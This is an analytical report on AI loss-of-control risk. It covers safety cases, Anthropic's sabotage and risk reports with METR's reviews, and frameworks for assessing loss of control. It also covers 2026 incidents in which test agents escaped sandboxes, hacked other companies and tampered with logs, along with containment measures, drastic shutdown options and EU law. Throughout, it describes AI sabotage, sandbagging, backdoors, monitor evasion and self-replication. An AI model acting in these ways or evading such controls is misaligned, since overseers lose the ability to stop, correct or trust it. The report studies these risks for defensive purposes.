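Halving the risk from granted access reduces the total risk slightly more than eliminating escape does. Better sandboxes may still be the right place to start, because they could take few resources to build, while halving the risk from granted access might mean taking away the access that makes agents useful.

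The three risks are probably not independent, since a deceptive model might use any route open to it. Because the risks are so small, this dependence hardly affects the total, which must lie between 2% (if the smaller risks arise only in cases where granted access also leads to catastrophe) and 4% (if no two ever happen together). It has more effect on how much a fix reduces the risk. An AI that cannot escape its sandbox may instead use the permissions it already has. If that happened in a third of the cases that better sandboxes prevented, the granted-access risk would rise to 2.3% and the total would be 3.37%, a reduction of 15% instead of 22%.

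The bigger difficulty is that nobody has reliable figures for any of the three. Assessors who can't estimate gradual transfer tend to leave it out of the sum, which has the same effect as estimating it at zero.

### Dividing a safety case in two

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A developer can divide a safety case in two using Shlegeris's distinction between catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment. The developer argues that no rogue deployment will start, and separately that no catastrophe will happen while there isn't one.

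The overall risk is then at most the chance that a rogue deployment starts plus the chance of a catastrophe if none does. If these are 0.5% and 1%, the total is at most 1.5%. The true risk is probably lower, because some rogue deployments would fail. But with this upper limit, the developer doesn't have to predict what an unmonitored copy would do, which would be very hard.

Each part needs its own evidence. To show that no rogue deployment will start, the developer has to examine who and what can read the weights or launch a job, and whether anyone would notice an unexplained copy. Starting a rogue deployment may take only a few actions, so these safeguards have to work nearly every time. For the other part, the developer can assume that the monitoring is running, but must show that it would catch a model quietly sabotaging research, or that the model is unable or unwilling to sabotage it.

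Gradual transfer falls under the second part because it involves no rogue deployment. However, a developer's evidence is about its own models and monitors. Those monitors would not raise an alarm if a government could no longer run its tax office by hand, so the developer cannot fully support a safety case for "no catastrophe".

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concentrates on the first part, assessing the risk of rogue deployments by agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. METR's assessment left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so a company could not use it as evidence for the second part.

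### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic tried out this kind of argument in October 2025 to prepare for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. In a report on the company's models from that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

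METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine pathways that the company considered. One is a model copying itself out and operating alone, and another is a lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic. The other seven don't require a rogue deployment:

- doing safety research badly across the board
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- hiding back doors in code for later models to use
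- poisoning the training data of later models
- leaking information to damage the developer
- sabotaging research at other AI companies
- distorting decisions in major governments

An assessment based only on escape tests would have missed most of the pathways on this list. The full list also leaves out gradual transfer, such as officials delegating too many decisions to AI. The last pathway covers only a model that distorts a government's decisions.

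Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. It also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. Anthropic (2025) said this evidence gave "strong reassurance" about pathways that need long, reliable work without detection, but less reassurance about other pathways. Shlegeris's argument may explain why, since a model that can't work alone for an hour might still cause a harm that takes only a few actions.

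METR saw the unredacted report and other internal material, and interviewed employees. It agreed that the risk was very low, both overall and for each pathway, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on a misaligned goal without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read. Anthropic's claim about complex tasks also didn't cover simple thoughts, such as recognising a test. METR thought a model with such limited ability was unlikely to have significant hidden misalignment.

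Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a model would gain from pretending to be weak. Anthropic argued that an unreliable model gets less access and so has fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a misaligned model might still want to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. If METR is right, poor results on ability tests are weaker evidence of low risk than they appear to be.

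The review seems to have improved the report. An early draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. Still, much of the report's case depended on Opus 4's weaknesses, which companies were working hard to remove from its successors.

### The August 2026 risk report

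By February 2026 Anthropic had to argue that a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed little risk. It now described the threat in terms of the access a model could gain if developers and governments relied on it heavily. The model could use that access to manipulate their decisions or plant security flaws in their software. Anthropic also counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as part of the threat, and again judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR (2026) mainly objected that the model might recognise when people were testing it, which would weaken the evidence that it was well behaved.

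Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this threat under the heading "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

The argument has eight claims, several of which depend on whether misalignment is known or unknown, and whether it is pervasive or limited to certain contexts. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment limited to certain contexts. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment, so for that category the argument relies mainly on the claim that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to exist.

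Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the models themselves. It judges the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four combined. This is reasonable if the four don't share a weakness. Suppose each had a one in five chance of failing to detect a misaligned model. If their errors were independent, the chance of all four failing would be one in 625. If a single fault made all four fail together, it would still be one in five. A model that recognises tests could make more than one kind of evidence misleading, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

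One of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic is right to argue for this separately, because every other estimate depends on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad the company had disclosed so much but criticised it for leaving cyber risk out of its core threat models. Anthropic also judges a catastrophe from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with one from its own internal use, which fits Shlegeris's view.

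METR reviewed two sections of the report separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the misalignment argument in October. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In Mowshowitz's summary (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

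METR had much better access for the November review, but that review concerned a different threat, the possibility that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about this threat. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

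The disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was accelerating the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it was probably too high but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so METR's suggestion of "roughly two" would have given the public more information. Outsiders can't easily check the underlying evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)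 explains.

Faster research makes every estimate go out of date sooner, though it doesn't add a fourth route to the sum. METR published its November review nearly four months after Anthropic fixed the list of models.

### What 19 studies can support

Company reports assess particular models, but in October 2026 Uuk and colleagues assessed the published evidence that AI systems in general have the properties that would make them hard to control. For each of 19 studies, they asked whether it measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

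Three of them independently rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each of these criteria, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" rating made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the direction of the results determined whether a finding was plausible or implausible. It was "weakly" so if most ratings were doubtful and "highly" so if most were reasonable.

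| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |

Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it can't be used in the sum above. Risks of 0.1% and 20% could both be weakly plausible if the studies were equally poor. None of the studies rated highly on whether its results would hold in the real world.

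Uuk and colleagues' rating for replication reflects two studies with conflicting results. It also covers only models available up to mid-2025, and openly released models have since copied themselves from country to country. These newer results might not raise the rating much, because the target machines were undefended. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, so the evidence may stay weak even if the abilities are real.

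The choice of studies could bias the verdict the other way. Uuk and colleagues selected them partly for their influence, and studies with alarming results tend to attract more attention than those that find nothing. The verdict was still only "weakly plausible", which should make readers cautious about citing any one of these experiments as proof.

The review also considers only AI systems that seek power without anyone intending it, not those that act on presumed human approval. It omits passive loss of control too, so its verdict of "weakly plausible" doesn't cover a gradual transfer of control.

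### What the incidents of 2026 add

The incidents of 2026 partly address the weakness that Uuk and colleagues found in every study. Agents broke into real companies' systems in situations that nobody had designed to provoke such behavior. These break-ins are much stronger evidence of reward hacking than an artificial test could provide.

The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. OpenAI's agents worked out how an examiner might check their answers, but Claude Mythos 5 mistook real computers for part of an exercise. A model can apparently be good at guessing how people will score it but bad at recognising whether its environment is real. The incidents add little evidence about self-preservation or replication, because there is no sign that the agents tried to get away.

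How often such things happen is still unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's widest search of its records, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The final count therefore depends on how well one of the company's own models detects misbehaviour by others.

These cases should raise the estimate for escape, but by less than it may seem. Suppose someone had arrived at the 1% in the sum by assuming a 10% chance that an AI would escape and a 10% chance that an escape would end in catastrophe. After 2026, the first number has to be close to 100%, which would raise the risk from escape to about 10% if the second stayed the same. But the second should fall, because the agents that escaped were trying to pass a test, and such an escape is much less likely to end in catastrophe than one by an AI seeking power.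 The estimate for gradual transfer should hardly change, since none of the incidents tested whether institutions could take back decisions they had handed to AI.

### Three frameworks and the routes they leave out

Some researchers have tried to build general methods for assessing loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a score. Barrett and colleagues adapt a method that engineers use to find hazards in safety-critical systems. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws on how intelligence agencies watch for threats.

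| Framework | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A model's motives, abilities and skill at evading monitors | Accidents without a bad motive; gradual transfer |
| Barrett and colleagues | How people direct and check a system that contains AI | Groups of agents; AI that modifies itself; systems with no single controller; control shared by people and AI |
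| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Signs of seven kinds of model behaviour | How far institutions depend on AI |

#### Scoring the model

Huang and colleagues score three factors and multiply the scores, because they think loss of control requires all three. Misaligned motive includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Harm-enabling capability includes working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring evasion includes deception and sabotage of controls. The researchers measure 13 such aspects in all, using 29 sets of tasks.

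A test of whether the score predicted failures put 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitor running on GPT-4.1, an older model, missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

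The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built each scenario by combining one motive, one ability and one form of evasion from their own list, which makes a high correlation more likely. Real incidents may not combine these elements in the same way. Still, the score reflected a difference that ability tests would miss. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which the researchers attribute to differences in evasion.

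Because the scores are multiplied, a model that scores zero for motive gets a total of zero, however capable it is. An honest AI that efficiently runs a tax office would get the lowest possible score, even if the government could no longer manage without it. So would the power company's assistant if it disabled safety equipment because it took a badly worded request literally. Including sycophancy reduces this problem a little, since flattering advisers are part of Davidson's version of gradual disempowerment, but all the simulated cases involve models that actively misbehave.

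#### Examining the whole system

Barrett and colleagues use a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a loop in which a controller gives instructions, an actuator carries them out, and a sensor reports back on the process under control. Finally, they ask how each part of the loop could lead to an unsafe action.

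At the power company, an engineer might be the controller, the AI assistant the actuator and the grid the process. If the assistant also writes the engineer's daily report on the grid, it is also the sensor, and she can't use the report as an independent check on its work. A score for the model alone would not reveal this, because the fault is in how the company arranged the work. The method therefore suits accidents and misuse of granted access particularly well. Barrett and colleagues also consider how control can degrade in stages, which is relevant to gradual transfer.

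Barrett and colleagues have so far worked out their framework only for a simple loop during normal operation. They acknowledge that it does not yet fully cover systems with no single controller, such as Critch's production web, or groups of AI agents. The second gap means it can't give a good account of the attack on Hugging Face. The tax office is a harder case than it looks, since people and AI share control of it. Barrett and colleagues don't try to assess whether an AI has dangerous goals, so their method can show that an agent has too much access but not how likely the agent is to abuse it.

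#### Watching for warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. At Level 0 of their scale, nobody has observed any of these, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires a consistent pattern of them. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the highest, control has fundamentally broken down and corrections don't work.

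These are warning levels more than grades of severity, because they combine how bad an event is with how often and where it happens. They fit the attack on Hugging Face poorly. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it measurably harmed another company, and some agents tampered with the records of their actions, which suggests Level 4. The scale dates from February 2026, before anyone had reported a test that affected outside systems to this extent.

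Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. But all seven of their indicators describe what a model does, so a country could hand its tax system, courts and power grid to well-behaved AI and remain at Level 0.

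## Which protective measures each model calls for

A company whose agents are trying to get out of a sandbox needs a better sandbox, but that would not help a country that has handed its courts and power grid to well-behaved AI. To take back its decisions, the country needs people who can do the work, such as trained court clerks. The table matches each route with the measures that deal with it most directly.

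| Route | Most direct measures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of confinement | Independent tests of an answer before anyone acts on it | The harm appears only after the test |
| Sandbox escape | Isolation from the internet and other systems; limits on outgoing data | The AI misuses a connection that its work requires |
| Internal rogue deployment | Tight control of the weights; a record of every job on the company's processors | The AI does harm inside an approved job |
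| External rogue deployment | Tight control of the weights; limits on outgoing data; checks by cloud providers | Someone publishes the weights, or copies run on private machines |
| Misuse of granted access | Narrow permissions; human approval of serious actions | The AI misleads the person who approves, or does harm through its reports |
| Gradual transfer of decisions | Tested ways to take decisions back; staff who can still do the work | Nobody with the power to go back wants to |

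Most of these measures cost money or make the AI less useful, so few organisations will adopt them all. An organisation that plans for only one route will probably miss the problems in the right-hand column.

### Isolation and limits on outgoing data

Isolating an agent means running it on machines with no path to the internet or to the rest of the company's network. If the agent's work requires some connection, the developer can limit how much data leaves through it. This can delay the theft of very large weights by months, as in the earlier one-terabyte example, but it does little to stop small messages, such as a password or a harmful command.

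OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July at a shared server that supplied all of them with software. A developer can remove that kind of weak point by putting everything an agent will need inside the sandbox beforehand. But an agent whose task involves the web then has to work with an imitation of it, which somebody has to build and keep up to date.

Isolation also doesn't prevent agents from misusing access that people grant on purpose. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, gives the example of AISI's hacking exercises, where agents misused internet access that AISI had given them. Bhushan blames this on the agents being able to do more than AISI meant to authorise.

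### Guarding the weights and accounting for processors

A rogue deployment needs both weights and processors, so a developer can try to withhold either. The developer can protect the weights by letting very few people and programs read the files and having everyone else send requests to a running model. This works against thieves and careless employees as well as the AI. It is the main defence against an external deployment, but it is useless once anyone has published the weights.

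An internal deployment is harder to prevent because the developer's machines already hold the weights, so the developer also needs compute accounting, a record of what each processor is running and who approved it. The developer has to match every job to a person who asked for it and stop the jobs that nobody claims, because comparing totals could miss a dangerous amount of computing. In a data centre with 100,000 processors, which provide 2.4 million processor-hours a day, records accurate to 0.1% could miss 2,400 processor-hours, enough to keep 100 processors running all day. Shlegeris thought that even ten processors for one hour could be dangerous.

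Even perfect records would show only that a job was approved. A model that sabotages safety research while doing its assigned work and a copy that a senior manager approved for use against his rivals in the company would both appear as ordinary research jobs.

### Narrow permissions and human approval

An agent needs access to systems to do its job, so the people who deploy it have to limit the damage it can do with that access. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. The software has to enforce these limits, since an instruction alone did not stop the coding agent that wiped a production database.

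When a task requires dangerous permissions, a person can approve each serious action before the agent carries it out. This works only if there are few enough actions to review carefully. If the power company's assistant issues 1,000 commands a day and an engineer takes one minute to check each, she would need almost 17 hours a day and would soon be approving commands without reading them. If she reviewed only the 20 that could cut off someone's electricity or would be hard to undo, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. But any dangerous command the company failed to include would run without her approval.

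Approval also tends to weaken as agents prove useful. Bollinger and colleagues found that people start to check the agents' output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. An approval step meant to prevent misuse of access may work well in its first month but become a formality by its second year, which is an example of gradual transfer.

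Neither measure does much about biased reports, which an AI can write without special permissions and an official may approve without noticing the bias.

### The advice of Stix and colleagues, applied to a power grid

Stix and colleagues recommend managing an AI's deployment context (what it is for and the environment it works in), its affordances (their term for access) and its permissions. They focus on the AI's setting because people can already decide where to use a model and what to connect it to, while researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

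They list critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples of high-stakes contexts. Suppose the power company wants its assistant to install software updates at substations.

The company would start with the deployment context, which is clearly high-stakes, and then ask how a failure could spread. A blackout might stop water pumps and telephone networks, and an automated electricity-trading system might react to the sudden change and make the shortage worse. Stix and colleagues recommend looking for such chains of failures with threat modelling and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

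Next, the company would list everything the assistant could reach and check whether the task requires each connection. The assistant has to reach the computers that receive updates, but it may not need a connection to the safety equipment, in which case the company should remove it. For each connection that remains, the company would consider every action it makes possible and the worst possible result.

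Finally, the company would cut the assistant's permissions to the minimum. The assistant might prepare updates for every substation but install them at only one substation at a time, after an engineer has approved. Stix and colleagues accept that close oversight has drawbacks and advise weighing the risks of reducing it against the benefits of broader permissions. After a storm that damaged 40 substations, for instance, approving one installation at a time could prolong the blackout. The company might decide in advance on wider emergency permissions that expire after a day.

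They also warn that a highly advanced AI could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. This is a good reason not to let the engineer who works with the assistant every day widen its permissions on her own.

An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to know the AI's goals. Removing the connection to the safety equipment protects the substations equally from a scheming AI and from an honest one that misreads a request to reduce false alarms. The approach is weaker against commercial pressure, because the company that judges whether a permission is necessary also profits from granting it. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push AI into more high-stakes uses with broader access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control if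 something goes wrong. From then on, people would have to keep preventing anything that could trigger that loss, indefinitely, through rules on acceptable uses, emergency plans and constant monitoring.

Checking permissions one at a time may also miss a gradual transfer of control. Each new permission at the power company could pass every test while the staff forgot how to run the grid.

### Keeping a way back

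If an institution wants to be able to take back a decision it hands to an AI, it has to settle beforehand how it would do that, who could order it, and how long it would take. It also needs people who can still do the work.

This doesn't require keeping the whole staff. In the earlier example, a government needed 6,000 caseworkers to assess taxes and benefits by hand. If it kept 600 to decide a tenth of the cases without AI, and each experienced caseworker could train three recruits a year, it would have 2,400 caseworkers after one year and 9,600 after two. That would be enough even under the more complicated rules, which required 9,000. If it had let everyone go, it would have nobody to train the first recruits.

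The 600 staff would also provide an early warning. If their cases take longer every year, the rules are becoming too complex for people to apply, and a staff count would not reveal this problem. An annual drill, in which one region works without AI for a week, could expose other problems, such as records that only the AI can read.

Outsiders can also watch for some signs that an institution is drifting towards dependence on AI. Bollinger and colleagues list procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings among these signs, and rate them as easy to collect but only moderately informative.

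Spare staff cost money every year and seem to achieve nothing until something goes wrong. A company that keeps them has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so competition discourages this measure in the way Critch describes. A government could require every company on its territory to keep a trained reserve, but it could not require this of other countries.

### What OpenAI changed after July

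OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face shows how some of these measures work in practice. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. By the time of the disclosure, smaller training runs were continuing but the largest planned ones remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

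The company strengthened its sandboxes and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It redesigned its network barriers so that breaching one would not by itself give access to the internet. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them.

OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were now expected to pause the work.

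#### The September escape

On 20 September, an agent being tested on information search gained limited internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing the August measures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It had said it would confirm the repair and test the system further before resuming.

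Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the stop mechanism failed. Detection was much faster than in the spring, when agents exchanged messages for about two weeks before a team noticed. But it may have missed other activity. Kahn reports that the research organisation Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

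During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

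#### Offline training and a faster stop

In October, OpenAI described its new offline training environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and said it had set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated from each other. It is much better for a company to learn of such weaknesses from its own tests than from a victim, but they are also a reason not to rely on any one barrier.

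By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training its leading models without live internet access. A model and its safeguards now have to pass one safety review before staff can use the model outside research, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to escape.

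OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new central system, which tracks models at work across its research infrastructure and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. This matters because a broken stop mechanism left a model running in September.

An agent that issued one command a second could have issued 9,000 commands in the two and a half hours after the September alert, compared with 35 under the new system. But the new system's 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. The August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes and then allowed staff another 30 to investigate. In an hour, the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments could install a working copy of a model on another machine. OpenAI has since removed the human delay in one important case by automatically pausing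 the work if a research model reaches the internet.

An automatic pause works best for events that are easy to define. A model that does safety research badly on purpose would not trigger this pause, because it can do so without leaving its sandbox. Isolation also matters less once a model passes its first review, because OpenAI's employees can then use it with access to the internet and the company's own systems. At that stage, the company depends mostly on behavioural tests, monitoring and the permissions it grants the model.

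### Finding an AI that has escaped

A developer's halt system cannot stop copies on other people's computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI runs across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull". Companies are instead combining ways to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need.

Someone first has to notice the AI. Bollinger and colleagues studied how much people outside the AI companies could learn from public information and the technical signs that security analysts use. They identified 12 kinds of evidence, which differ widely, as the examples below show.

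| Evidence | How feasible it is to collect | How much it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates users or disobeys them | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies spreading across computer systems | Low, but high with a regulator's powers | High |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |

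The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, already collects published conversations and has documented hundreds of incidents. Outsiders can do this without help from AI companies or intelligence agencies. But Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone, because companies hold many of the most useful records. The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, since the decisive evidence came from the two companies' private records.

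Cloud providers are in a better position to act, since they can close an account, switch off its rented machines and preserve the records for investigators. They would need to warn one another to do this well. If an AI had 100 copies spread evenly over five providers and only one provider acted, 80 copies would still be running. Bollinger and colleagues therefore recommend formal arrangements for sharing data between infrastructure companies and independent monitors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal from October 2026, goes further and asks governments to require companies that host models to secure their systems.

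Hijacked machines are more difficult. They belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and switching off a hospital's server could hurt patients.

Governments would also have to work out who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, asked participants to act as senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as one of their main needs, because it would shape the international response. A president who mistook the agents' attack for a Chinese operation might retaliate against China, and one who wrongly blamed a rogue AI might let a hostile government go unpunished.

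### Drastic options and their side effects

If an AI had spread around the world and ordinary measures had failed, a government might consider more extreme ones. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three in November 2025: deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, and detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He considered only options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could, in theory, carry out alone at short notice. His paper therefore leaves out more local measures, which a government would probably try first.

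None of the three looks reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of the study. An AI built to hunt another would need to be very capable, so people would have a second powerful system to control. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains that shutting down the internet may be practically impossible because it has so many cables and alternative routes. A shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI running on their own machines and make it much harder for the people trying to remove them to communicate.

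The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. If a shutdown reduced that by only a tenth, it would cost about $30 billion a day, as much as the total damage in the least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues examined.

Disabling an AI's hardware with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion has the worst side effects. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out street lights in Hawaii. A pulse strong enough to disable the AI could also disable power grids, water supplies and hospitals over a huge area. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war and retaliate.

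These options could make sense only if the likely alternative were close to human extinction, and a government would have to be confident of that while it still had time to act. In a bounded loss of control, where people can eventually contain the damage, the response could easily do more harm than the AI. This is a strong reason to spend money earlier on isolation, protection of weights and cooperation between cloud providers. These measures are cheap by comparison and do little harm if the alarm is false.

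### Containment and control

Most of the changes developers made after the summer of 2026 were to containment. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, who helped write its scale of warning levels, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that this is not enough. She says that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

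The distinction in her title is sound. A sandbox may help people stop an AI, but it doesn't help them steer or correct it. The agent that caused Amazon's outage was running where it was supposed to, with permissions it had. Developers also build models for eventual use outside a sandbox, so containment can offer protection for only part of the time a model is running.

Her claim about seeing is too strong for some measures. A machine with no network connection keeps an agent offline whether or not anyone notices it trying to get out, and nobody needs to monitor a permission that was never granted. The claim fits misuse of granted access much better, since a biased report or poisoned training data does its damage because nobody recognises it.

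Better detection would not have been enough in several of the cases from 2026 either. OpenAI had warnings in May and June but did not act on them in time, and in September the monitoring worked but the shutdown failed. Companies need people who understand the alerts and are willing to stop expensive work because of them, and a shutdown mechanism they have tested.

With gradual transfer, the facts may be easy to find. The minister in charge of the tax office can look up how many caseworkers she has left and how many she would need. If she has let the number fall too far, better monitoring of the AI will not restore the lost staff.

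## What laws and company safety rules cover

Government rules for the most powerful AI models would not require that minister to keep enough caseworkers, because the most important ones, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), put their duties on the companies that develop the models. Legislators passed both before anyone had reported an agent escaping from a test and attacking another company, so lawyers now disagree about whether the EU's rules apply to the best-documented escapes.

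### The EU's definition of loss of control

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

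Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes of loss of control.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the assessment as a cycle. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, identifies and analyses its model's risks, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is low enough. The company has to consider what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. This requirement is sensible because models in AISI's hacking exercises misbehaved at very different rates.

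The definition fits the faster routes well. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, people had lost the ability to reliably stop a model, whether or not it did any damage. It fits gradual transfer badly, because a minister who depends on AI to run her tax office can still direct it, modify it or shut it down, even though shutting it down would leave her unable to collect taxes.

### Models still in testing

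The EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It separately exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The preamble says the aim is to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The scope of these exemptions matters a great deal because most of the escapes of 2026 happened during tests.

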